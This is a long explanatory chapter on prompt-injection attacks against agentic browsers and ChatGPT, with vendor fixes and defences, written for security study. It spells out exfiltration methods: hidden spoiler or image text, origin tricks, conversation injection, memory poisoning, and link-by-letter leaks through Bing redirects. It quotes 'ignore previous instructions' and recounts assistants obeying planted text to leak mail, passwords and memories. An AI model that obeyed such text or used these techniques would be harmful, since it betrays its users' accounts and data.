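The leak from the Pacman project could happen only after somebody connected an assistant to GitHub. Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, doesn't require this step because its assistant can open any site with the user's logins. A user who reads her webmail in Comet has already given the assistant access to it.

In the summer of 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, was preparing to give its own assistant, Leo, similar abilities. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, examined Comet for comparison and found that it followed instructions on the pages it read. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) describes an attack in which a Reddit comment lets a stranger log in to the user's Perplexity account.

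### From the comment to the mailbox

The injected text was behind a spoiler tag, which covers a passage until the reader clicks on it. Sites like Reddit escape what their users write, so a script in the same place would not have run. But escaping doesn't change plain English, and the spoiler tag hid the words only on the screen, so they remained in the page's text.

The user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model, including the covered comment, without distinguishing the user's instructions from the page's content. Browsers have no protection at this point, because no private data has yet moved between sites. The leak was drive-by, since the user did nothing more after this click.

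The assistant then opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read her email address. A script on the Reddit page could have requested the same account page, but the same-origin policy would have kept it from reading the response unless Perplexity had expressly allowed it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). The policy would also have kept the script from reading the account page in a frame. No browser rule stopped the assistant, because it went to the account page directly, as a person would, instead of reading it from inside Reddit.

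Next, the assistant went to Perplexity's login page, entered the user's email address and requested a one-time password, which Perplexity sends by email. The user was already logged in, which would have interfered with this step, so the injected text sent the assistant to the same host name with a full stop at the end (`perplexity.ai.`). Van Kesteren (2022) explains, in a discussion of the standard for web addresses, that host names with and without the final full stop normally count as distinct origins. A login at one presumably does not carry over to the other, so Perplexity treated the user as logged out.

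A script that tried to submit this form from another site would have faced defences against cross-site request forgery. In this attack, one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another as if the visitor had intended it. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, describes several defences. A site can put an unpredictable value, called a token, in its form and refuse any request without it. A script on another site cannot read the form, so it cannot learn the token. The site can also check a header, set by the browser, that shows whether a request came from the site's own pages. The assistant would have passed whichever of these checks Perplexity used, because it loaded the real login page and filled in the real form.

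This step was the least protected, because anyone who knows a person's email address can usually ask a site to send a login password to it. Sites allow this because only the owner of the mailbox can read what arrives.

The assistant then opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read the password. A script on another site can open Gmail in a new window, and the browser may send the cookies that identify the user to Gmail, but the same-origin policy stops the script from reading the page. An assistant can use the login and also read the page. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that current agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests their assistants make. Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that assessed several of these browsers, liken the result to request forgery, except that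 the attacker also sees the response.

Finally, the assistant replied to the attacker's Reddit comment with the email address and the password. The forgery checks would have blocked a script on another site that tried to post in the user's name. Only escaping would have stopped a script inside the comment, because that script would have run with Reddit's own origin and passed the checks. Neither defense stopped the assistant, which typed its reply into the reply box on Reddit's page from the user's account.

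Chaikin and Sahib published a recording of the attack but give no figure for how often it worked. Nobody demonstrated access to bank accounts or company systems, though Chaikin and Sahib write that the attack could reach both, and the full title of the Hacker News thread *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site* (2025) includes "drain your bank account". A bank may well require more than an emailed password before it moves money. Losing control of a mailbox is still serious because many services send login passwords and reset links by email, and the same steps should work against any service that relies on email alone.

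### A leak without a server

In most of the earlier leaks, the data went to the attacker's own server, so vendors could respond by limiting which addresses the product would contact. In the Comet attack, the browser had to contact only Reddit, Perplexity and Google. A blocklist of known malicious servers would not have included these sites, and an allowlist without them would have made Comet useless. The attacker needed only a Reddit account and could collect the data by reading the thread where he had commented.

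Sending stolen data out through a Reddit reply has drawbacks for the attacker. The assistant can reply only if the user is logged in to Reddit. The reply is public, so somebody else may use the password first or report the comment. One-time passwords also expire quickly, so the attacker has to watch the thread. Other stolen text, such as the contents of a message, would stay useful for longer.

Trail of Bits found a version of the attack that doesn't post the data publicly. The testers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing injected text. When the user asked for a summary of her Instagram page or of the last message she had received, the assistant collected the names of her contacts or snippets of other messages. If the assistant had a tool for typing into pages, it could send them back through the Instagram chat. Because the data can stay within Instagram, comparing origins would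 not catch this leak. Trail of Bits expects the same attack to work on any site that displays what other users write, such as Reddit, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia.

Some products restricted which addresses their assistants could open. The testers got around this by having the assistant open a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia, a permitted site, with the stolen word in the host name. The address led nowhere, but the browser still had to look it up, and anyone who could watch that unencrypted lookup could read the word. An ordinary commenter can rarely watch such traffic, so the Reddit reply is the more practical method. The products' makers declined coordinated disclosure, so the products remain anonymous and outsiders cannot check whether anyone has fixed them.

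### What Perplexity fixed

Brave reported the Comet flaw on the day it found it and published less than four weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
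| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes its account |
| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity has not fully stopped this kind of attack and reports it again |

Brave's test of 13 August and its later finding need not conflict. Brave wrote that Perplexity had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here", so the original comment may have stopped working while a variation still worked. Chaikin and Sahib do not describe such a variation or what Perplexity had changed. Comet is not open source, so they could only test it from outside.

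Perplexity had already seen attacks very similar to this one. It hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before the launch, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes what the testers found in April 2025. In each of their five attacks, a user asked the assistant to summarize a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In one, the page told the assistant to copy and submit the text of a second, "abuse detection" page for verification. The second page redirected to Gmail, and the assistant copied and submitted the user's mail instead.

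Another attack used two pages. The first contained a fake message from the user, saying that she had meant to ask about a different page and that the assistant could share personal information with that site. The second page contained a request for her mail that relied on this false permission.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Three months later, Brave again used a summary request to reach the user's Gmail, this time with only a comment on somebody else's site. An accident during the audit may help explain how the gaps could reopen. One injected text contained a false system warning with several spelling mistakes, and the assistant followed it. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fake and ignored it. If such a small change can make an attack fail, other small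 changes can probably make a failed attack succeed. A vendor that retests only the reported wording therefore learns little about how its product will respond to other wordings.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that Perplexity later described browser agents' access to logged-in accounts as an "unexplored attack surface". This seems inconsistent with the audit it had paid for in April, in which testers explored that access.

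### Brave's four remedies

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes that they said could have prevented attacks like theirs.

Chaikin and Sahib wanted the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's content when it sends both to the model, and always to treat the page as untrusted. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, replies, "If only it were that easy!" He writes that developers had been trying to do this for nearly three years and nobody had shown a convincing way. Chaikin and Sahib partly concede this, and add that once a model has read untrusted content, the browser has to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

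The next proposal is therefore that, before the browser carries out an action, something other than the model that chose it should check whether it fits the user's request. The Reddit attack would have been easy to catch this way, because summarising a thread doesn't require requesting a login password. The check would be much harder if the user had asked the assistant to deal with her email, because opening messages and sending replies would then be part of the job.

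Brave also proposed that the assistant should always ask for the user's approval immediately before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and should never click past a browser's warning about an insecure connection. If the assistant had asked before posting the Reddit reply, the user could have seen that it contained her email address and a password. The protection depends on which actions count as sensitive, as Rehberger's attack on Operator had shown with a text box that sent its contents without a submit button.

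The last proposal was to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that users cannot enter the more powerful mode by accident. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. A summary tool without that access could not have read the password, even if it had obeyed the comment. This is the only one of the four proposals that would have protected the mailbox without relying on a model or the user to judge correctly.

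Sahib, who leads privacy work at Brave, defended the list in the Hacker News thread. Several commenters objected that a check by a model only lowers the odds of a successful attack. One argued that odds are the wrong measure, because an attacker chooses his input and a defence has to withstand the worst text he can write. Sahib replied that Brave had never thought such checks were enough. He called them "necessary, not sufficient" and said a measure that catches 90 per cent of the easy attacks is worth having as long as it isn't the only one. Both points seem right, but for different attackers. Most of the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues found on real pages was crude, and an imperfect check would probably stop much of it. It would be less likely to stop someone who can test his wording against the product until it works.

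Sahib called isolation the most important of the four and the hard part, because people want agentic browsing for the things it can do in their accounts. A commenter agreed that it was the best idea on the list but noted that an assistant confined to Reddit could still obey a comment there and leak what it saw on Reddit, for instance through an image in its summary. Isolation would reduce the attack to something like cross-site scripting on a single site, which is still serious.

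Willison doubted Brave as much as Perplexity. Brave was criticising Comet while building the same kind of assistant, which seemed to him to leave it open to the same criticism. He strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". He noted that Sahib knew of CaMeL, a research design that Willison considers a credible approach to prompt injection. But Brave's list did not include it, so his objection to the first remedy still applied.

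The agentic browsing feature Brave later built relies mainly on isolation. By May 2026, Brave was offering it for early testing, off by default and in a separate profile that shares no logins with the user's normal one. A second model checks the first. Brave told testers that these safeguards do not eliminate prompt injection. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, but he does not say which ones or offer evidence that OpenAI took them from Brave.

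### Text that people cannot see

Comet's users can also take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Brave reported on 1 October 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in these screenshots, and published the details on 21 October. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) describes instructions written in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person looking at the image sees only yellow. Comet extracted the words and passed them to its model without distinguishing them from the user's question. The researchers suspect that it used text recognition software, but could not confirm this from outside.

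In the demonstration, as Willison describes it in a note on *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the user asked who the author of an image was. The image showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page, found her email address, and opened an outside URL with the email address added to it. This time the data went to an outside server, so a limit on unknown URLs might have stopped the leak.

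The limit would have had to stop the attack on its own, because a filter that examines the page's text would have found nothing. Such a filter might remove hidden elements from the markup or search for suspicious phrases, but the words in the image were not in the markup. They were only slight differences in colour until Comet turned them into text, after a page filter would have run.

A vendor could run the same filter again on the text it extracts from a screenshot. But that text doesn't show which words were faint, so the filter can no longer use its best clue, that somebody tried to hide them. To recover that clue, the software would have to measure how visible each passage was in the original image.

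This attack requires the user to take a screenshot and ask about it, while the August attack through Reddit needed only one click on a summary button. The attacker also has to place an image on a page, which he could do in a comment on sites that accept pictures there.

In Brave's second case in October, all of the instructions were visible on the page, so a filter for hidden text would have let them through. Fellou, another agentic browser, had some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible page content. The user only had to tell the assistant to go to the attacker's page, without asking for a summary, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model on arrival. In the demonstration, which Willison also describes, the assistant read the page, went to Gmail to get the title of the latest email, and was to add that title to a web address on the researchers' site.

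Brave had reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August, two months before it published. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether Fellou or Perplexity had fixed anything in the meantime. Brave also delayed disclosing a flaw in a third browser at its maker's request, and later identified the browser as Opera Neon.

Chaikin and Sahib write that, until something better exists, browsers should keep agentic browsing separate and let the assistant open sites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. The Fellou user had explicitly asked the assistant to open one page, so to follow Brave's advice, the browser would have had to treat Gmail as outside her request.

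## November 2025: blog comments that reached ChatGPT's memories

Brave's researchers wanted agentic browsers to separate reading web pages from access to the user's accounts. ChatGPT's ordinary chat window already had a similar separation, because one model read web pages and another had the information ChatGPT held about the user. *HackedGPT* (2025), published by Tenable, which sells security products, describes how a blog comment got past this separation and extracted private data. Tenable's researchers did most of the work on GPT-4o and then repeated several attacks on GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August.

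### Two models and a link check

ChatGPT adds the user's stored memories to OpenAI's instructions at the start of each conversation, so its main model has those memories in its context whatever the user asks about. If that model also read web pages, a stranger's comment would be in the same context as the user's private details.

Tenable found that when the main model needed a web page, it called a tool that passed the job to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the memories or the conversation. SearchGPT read the page and wrote an answer, which ChatGPT sometimes reworked before giving it to the user.

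The researchers inferred this from ChatGPT's responses. Part of their evidence is that ChatGPT called itself SearchGPT while browsing, but this proves little because models are often wrong about themselves. A better test used a memory saying that the user wanted emojis in every response, and the emojis were missing when SearchGPT answered.

The second barrier was the link check that OpenAI had introduced in December 2023. Before the chat window displayed a link or loaded an image, it sent the address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe`, and it left out any link that the service marked as unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the rules, but Tenable concluded from its experiments that the result depended on the trust level of the domain and subdomain, the parameters in the address, and the topic of the conversation.

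Together, the two barriers should have contained a hostile comment. If a comment included an instruction to reveal the user's memories, SearchGPT might have followed it, but it had no access to them. The main model had access, but in theory it never read the comment. Willison's lethal trifecta requires private data and an attacker's text in the same model, and here each model had only one of the two. If that separation failed, the link check should have blocked the attacker's address.

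### How the comment got across

Tenable set up its own blogs, filled them with dummy content and left instructions for SearchGPT in the comment sections. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a post, SearchGPT followed the instructions in the comment. Tenable calls ChatGPT "extremely susceptible" to injected text while browsing but gives no success rates. OpenAI had presumably kept private data away from SearchGPT because it expected the model to sometimes follow instructions on a web page.

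The comment got around this design by making SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions for ChatGPT. The summary went into the conversation like any other answer. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the conversation so far, as it does before every response, and followed the instructions, which appeared as part of its own earlier answer. Tenable calls this technique Conversation Injection.

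The main model may have given this text higher priority than it would have given the page. The WASP benchmark paper notes that OpenAI has trained some of its models to give text from tools the lowest priority. ChatGPT's earlier answers probably don't count as text from a tool, even if a stranger determined their content.

Instructions to ChatGPT at the end of a summary would have made a user suspicious, so Tenable hid them using a bug in how the chat window displayed blocks of code. The first line of a code block can name the programming language, and the window did not display anything after the first word on that line. The hidden words stayed in the conversation, where the main model could read them. The user could have found them only by copying the answer and pasting it elsewhere.

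The same method could change what ChatGPT remembered. Tenable's advisory on this flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), explains that SearchGPT had no access to the memory but could print an instruction that made the main model write to it. The planted memory contained an instruction to leak data in every later response. Rehberger's 2024 attack worked in much the same way, except that the instruction to save the memory did not have to pass through a model without memory access.

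Using a separate model to read web pages protects private data only if the product also treats that model's output as untrusted. SearchGPT's summary of a page is not safe just because SearchGPT wrote it, since a comment on the page can determine what the summary says. OpenAI could have shown the summary to the user and kept it out of the main model's context, but then the user could not have asked follow-up questions about it. It could also have let the main model read the summary but blocked it from loading images or saving memories for the rest of the conversation. Either measure would have made ChatGPT less useful, which may be why OpenAI used neither.

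### Spelling with links that cannot change

The main model now had the attacker's instructions and the user's data in the same context. The attacker still had to get past the link check to send the data out through an image address.

Tenable noticed that the check always accepted addresses on bing.com. Each result in Microsoft's search engine links to its own bing.com address, which records the click and forwards the browser to the site. So any site in Bing's index, including an attacker's, also has a bing.com address. The check approved that address, the browser requested the image from Bing, and Bing forwarded the request to the attacker's server. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service". OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) later cited the same weakness as a reason why lists of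 trusted sites are not enough, and introduced a check on whether the exact address was already public.

Bing's forwarding addresses are fixed, however, so an attacker cannot add private text to the end of one. From a single link, he can learn only that somebody requested it. But he can prepare several links and have the model choose among them so that its choices encode the data. Tenable had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To leak the word "Hello", ChatGPT displayed the images for H, E, L, L and O in turn, and the word could be read from the order of requests in the server's log.

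An attacker who made one page for every possible five-letter string would need 26⁵, or 11,881,376, pages. With one page per letter of the alphabet, the attacker needs only 26 pages and five requests, because each request reveals one letter of the string.

In practice, the log may be incomplete. "Hello" uses only four different links, and a browser that has just loaded the image for L may reuse it instead of requesting it again, so the server would receive four requests instead of five. Requests can also arrive out of order, and the five letters of "hello" can be arranged in 60 ways. Rehberger pointed out both difficulties in 2023, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He also suggests that an attacker could prepare thousands of links that stand for more than single letters. With one page for each of 2,000 first names, a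 single request would reveal the user's name. Spelling out a 300-character message would take 300 requests, so the method suits names, birthdays and short codes better than documents.

Rehberger had independently found other holes in the same check and reported them to OpenAI in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one that did not require spelling out the data. The check allowed windows.net, a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests to it. Rehberger rented some, and ChatGPT put the user's recent chat history directly into an image address there. He found a similar hole on apache.org. In both his attack and Tenable's, the check allowed a company's domain through which strangers could receive data.

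### What the user had to do

Tenable combined its techniques into four proofs of concept, which differ in what the user has to do and in how much they prove.

| Proof of concept | What the user does | What the attacker gains | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Asks for a summary of a blog post, then clicks a link at the end of it | A visit to his site from someone who trusts the link | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
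| Comment | Asks for a summary, then sends another message | Private data, through images | GPT-5 |
| Search | Asks a question that makes ChatGPT search the web | Control over the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Memory | Meets injected text once, then goes on using ChatGPT | Private data from later conversations | GPT-4o |

The phishing attack is the simplest, because SearchGPT can carry it out alone. It adds a link to its summary, which passes the check because it uses a Bing address. No private data leaks until the user clicks the link and types something into the attacker's site.

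The comment attack takes two ordinary requests from the user, who has no link to click and nothing to approve. She would escape it only by ending the conversation after the summary. The proof of concept depends on every part of the method, from the page reader following the comment's instructions to the forwarded images, so its success on GPT-5 is Tenable's most important result.

The search attack doesn't require the user to name a page. Tenable built a site about its own research team, under the invented name LLM Ninjas, and asked ChatGPT about the team. ChatGPT found the site, and SearchGPT followed the instructions in its text. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) explains how the site got into the search results. The site served the injected text only to OpenAI's software, which it recognised by headers in the request, and showed ordinary visitors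 a harmless page, so a user who opened the source to check the answer would have seen nothing wrong.

Tenable's search demonstration is weaker than it looks. Tenable had no competition for the top result because nobody else had a page about the LLM Ninjas. An attacker targeting people who ask about a common illness would have to outrank hospitals. The demonstration also only altered an answer and did not take private data, though Conversation Injection could presumably have followed.

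The memory attack lasts longest because, once ChatGPT has saved the false memory, any message in any conversation can set off a leak. ChatGPT did display a "Memory updated" notice when it saved the instruction, so an attentive user had one chance to notice the attack.

Tenable also showed that attackers could use a crafted link against ChatGPT, because it submitted the request in the link's address as soon as the page opened. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a similar flaw in Claude, where the link filled in a request containing invisible instructions. The user had to press Enter to send the request, but could not see those instructions.

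### What OpenAI fixed

Tenable said in its November article that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but did not specify which. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* repeats this without identifying them. The separate advisories are more specific but older.

| Flaw | Full report to OpenAI | Status in Tenable's advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Bing links that pass the link check | 10 December 2024 | Unresolved at publication |
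| Memories planted through a comment | 30 December 2024 | Unpatched at publication |
| Injected text met through a search | 30 December 2024 | No fix by 24 March 2025 |
| Requests that a link fills in and submits | 15 April 2025 | Fix announced on 11 July 2025 |

Tenable's timelines for its reports on the link check and planted memories consist mostly of unanswered requests for updates. It asked about planted memories six times between January and March 2025. The timelines give only Tenable's account, but Rehberger also asked OpenAI repeatedly about his own bypasses before he published and got no update.

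According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI released a fix for the fourth flaw to all users within about two weeks. Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted, and two days later OpenAI asked it for ideas. The eventual solution improved the link check and used the browser header that websites already check to block forged requests. The header check works whatever the model does, but no comparable header identifies who wrote a sentence in ChatGPT's own conversation.

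It is unclear how much of the comment attack still worked when Tenable published. According to Embrace The Red, the link check became substantially stricter around August 2025, the month GPT-5 appeared. Tenable says that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5 but doesn't give dates for the tests. The tests therefore show that a newer model did not remove the problem, but not that the Bing links still passed the check in November.

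### Leakage chains in 2026

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested later versions of ChatGPT and, unlike Tenable, counted their attempts. They treated ChatGPT as a black box, meaning they could not see its model, its standing instructions or how it passed text between its parts. The attacker in their study controls only a blog page, and the user asks ChatGPT to summarize it.

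Their first experiment used ChatGPT 5.3 and compared two ways to word the injected text. An older method, fake completion, makes it look as if the assistant has already finished the user's task, so the attacker's task seems to come next. The researchers' own method, exemplification, exploits the common practice of showing a model a few worked examples before the real task. The page begins with harmless content. A connecting passage then presents everything so far, including the user's request, as one of those examples, and the attacker's task follows as the real one.

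| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake completion | 136 | 4 | 3% |
| Exemplification | 168 | 121 | 72% |

The gap is much too large to be chance, but the 72 per cent applies to a narrow case. The attacker has to predict the user's request, and every request in the experiment was a plain instruction to summarise an address, which is a fairly safe guess for a blog page. All the prompts were in Korean, and Yang and colleagues noticed that small changes of tone affected the results. An attack also counted as a success if ChatGPT merely took up the attacker's task, and no private data left. Khodayari and colleagues had measured a rate below 2 per cent for injected texts from real web pages. The difference suggests how much an attacker can gain by writing for one product and one expected request.

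The second experiment, on ChatGPT 5.2, tested a complete leak with a made-up birthday that the researchers assumed to be in ChatGPT's memory. The attack had three steps after the user's request:

1. ChatGPT opened the blog page, which contained instructions that its styling hid from human readers.
2. The instructions sent it to a second document containing a jailbreak, because ChatGPT often refuses a direct request to put personal details in an address.
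3. ChatGPT opened an address on the researchers' server with the birthday in it.

The server's log for 3 February 2026 records the three requests within five seconds, the last containing the birthday in plain digits. Yang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate for the whole chain. The 72 per cent figure isn't enough to calculate one, because the two experiments used different models and the chain also depends on how often the jailbreak works.

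Since the researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, they cannot tell which barrier failed. Whichever model wrote the last address must have had both the birthday and instructions derived from the attacker's page in its context, which the two-model design was supposed to prevent. Six days earlier, OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT would automatically open only addresses already in its own index of the public web. An address built from a user's birthday should have failed that test, but Yang and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible explanation is that the check wasn't applied here. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger warns that OpenAI's developers may not apply it everywhere it is needed.

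### Which parts of the route reopened

Parts of Tenable's attack reappeared in several later disclosures, but none repeated the whole path from a blog comment to a stored memory. Most of these disclosures came from Radware, Permiso and Check Point, which sell security products.

Spelling out private text with fixed links was the first method to return. By September 2025 OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it could only open links exactly as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email with a ready-made link for each letter and digit. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email, found the private text and opened the links that spelled it out, one after another. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the leak did not require the user's browser to display an image.

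Radware also solved the problem of order by preparing a separate link for each character in each position. "Hello" then takes 26 × 5 = 130 prepared links, of which ChatGPT opens five. The two L's have different links, so neither request looks like a repeat, and the attacker can put the letters in order even if the requests arrive out of order. An eight-digit birthday needs 80 links. Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate for an improved version but not the number of attempts. It reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, so prepared links could still carry data out of ChatGPT when Tenable published its findings in November.

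The same disclosure included another attack that used planted memories. OpenAI had by then introduced two restrictions: ChatGPT could not use its memory in a conversation after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's links from memory. Radware used a shared file to plant a memory that told ChatGPT to read a certain email before answering any message. This avoided the first restriction because ChatGPT read its memory before the mailbox, and the second because the links were in the email.

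The phishing summary also reappeared in Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, where the user opened a page in Firefox and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT produced a correct summary and then a false security notice with the attacker's link, or a QR code for the user to scan with her phone. The chat window also loaded images from the attacker's web addresses, so the attacker could see the user's IP address, browser type and the time of her request. Permiso did not extract memories or conversation text. OpenAI could not reproduce the attack from the first report, dated 29 April 2026. It classed a fuller version of the report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report.

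Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a different way for data to leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can run programs in a closed environment without ordinary internet access, but that environment could still look up host names, which can contain private text. The attack began with a prompt that the user pasted in, or with a customised version of ChatGPT, so a comment alone would not have started it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 20 February 2026.

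The attack most like Tenable's alphabet targeted another company's product, Claude's chat application, which also stores memories. Claude's tool for opening pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the linked addresses with a website for a fake coffee shop. The site contained instructions for visiting AI assistants to identify their user by following links alphabetically, one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Like Tenable's search site, Paul's showed its instructions only to the assistant.

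Each page on Paul's site contained the links for the next letter, so he needed neither Bing's index nor a prepared list of positions. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the flaw internally, and it fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it had fetched. dyb argues in *The Read-Only Lie* that this closed one channel but left the underlying condition in place. The criticism is fair, since Claude still reads strangers' text with the user's memories in its context. But the fix does not depend on Claude recognising a trick, although it does mean that Claude can no longer follow a link from one page to the next.

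## December 2025 to 2026: defences in the model, at the exit and with the user

Anthropic's fix for the coffee-shop attack limits what Claude can do if an attacker fools it. Two statements from December 2025 help explain why such defences matter.

On 22 December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection, like the scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C had written for Britain's NCSC in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Before that December, companies had mostly patched leaks one at a time.

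OpenAI and David C give different reasons for their statements. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says the nature of prompt injection makes it hard to guarantee that a defence will work every time, so it wants to find new attacks before outsiders do. David C says a language model has no boundary between instructions and data to enforce. He advises developers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds, using safeguards that don't depend on a model. He writes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

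He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after programmers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

### Training the model on attacks

OpenAI's main effort went into an automated attacker, a language model that writes injected text. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which predicts how Atlas's agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the text, and can repeat this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI chose this method because the harmful tasks it worries about, such as a bank transfer, take many steps, and it is clear only at the end whether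 they have worked.

In one attack that the system found, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email during the task and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. One such version had reached all Atlas users by the time of the December post. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because its own attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. But the training covers only attacks that somebody has found, and the post gives no success rates from before or after, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. The WASP results give some reason for caution, because o1 and GPT-4o mini often strayed from the user's task despite earlier training of this general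 kind.

### Scanning the page first

A classifier is a separate program that examines a page before the assistant's model reads it and blocks the page if it seems to contain injected text. Perplexity released one called BrowseSafe in late 2025. In Tech Defused's report, the company calls it "one layer in a broader defence approach", alongside limited permissions and requests for the user's approval.

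Ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help text, so injected ones are hard to pick out. To address this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, paired each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection. The team, from Perplexity and two American universities, built 38,675 pairs. Most of the injections came from live pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and about a quarter of all the injections were in user-generated content. They trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, to score each attacked page higher than its clean copy by a set margin. The classifier therefore gains little from learning that attacked pages tend to cover certain topics.

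They compared it with large models that they simply asked to look for injections. The table shows results for pages supplied as HTML. The share of injections missed was calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rate, using the fact that the test had equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | Injections missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 2% | 1.4% |
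| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 1% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4.0% |

If a user opened a hundred clean pages, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag about 14 of them and BrowseSafe-Guard one or two. Even BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would be mostly false if attacks are rare. For example, if one page in a thousand contained an injection, it would flag about 13 or 14 clean pages for every attack it caught.

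Perplexity has a commercial interest in these results. Its classifier also had an advantage in the test because it was trained on pages that the team had collected and processed in the same way as the test pages, while the large models had only a prompt. The team started from live pages that an existing classifier or a list of phrase patterns had flagged, so the benchmark probably contains few attacks that both would miss. It therefore cannot measure how often a detector would miss such attacks.

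Models also detected fewer attacks when Chen and colleagues supplied pages as Markdown instead of HTML. The share detected fell by only about 4 percentage points for blunt texts such as "ignore previous instructions", but by 14 to 16 points for texts that gave the model a new role or mentioned tools it could supposedly use.

A classifier can help even when the assistant's own model is good at spotting attacks. The researchers asked 15 models to classify attacked pages and, in separate runs, to carry out a user's task on them. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model identified the page as an attack when asked to classify it. The six runs in which Khodayari and colleagues saw models point out an injection and then obey it were therefore less unusual than they seemed. If a separate classifier flags a page, ordinary software can withhold it from the assistant,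 whatever the assistant's model would have done.

David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He tells buyers to beware of any supplier who claims their product can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those who can explain how their product reduces it.

### What the success rates measure

An attack success rate means little unless readers know the number of attempts and how the attacker chose them. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, the attacker adapted its texts and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the safeguards from the first preview of Anthropic's browser extension, and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The improvements included better classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers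 Press AI Weak Spots*. In the same test, the rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 fell from 13.8 to 1.9 per cent, so the new safeguards made more difference than the newer model.

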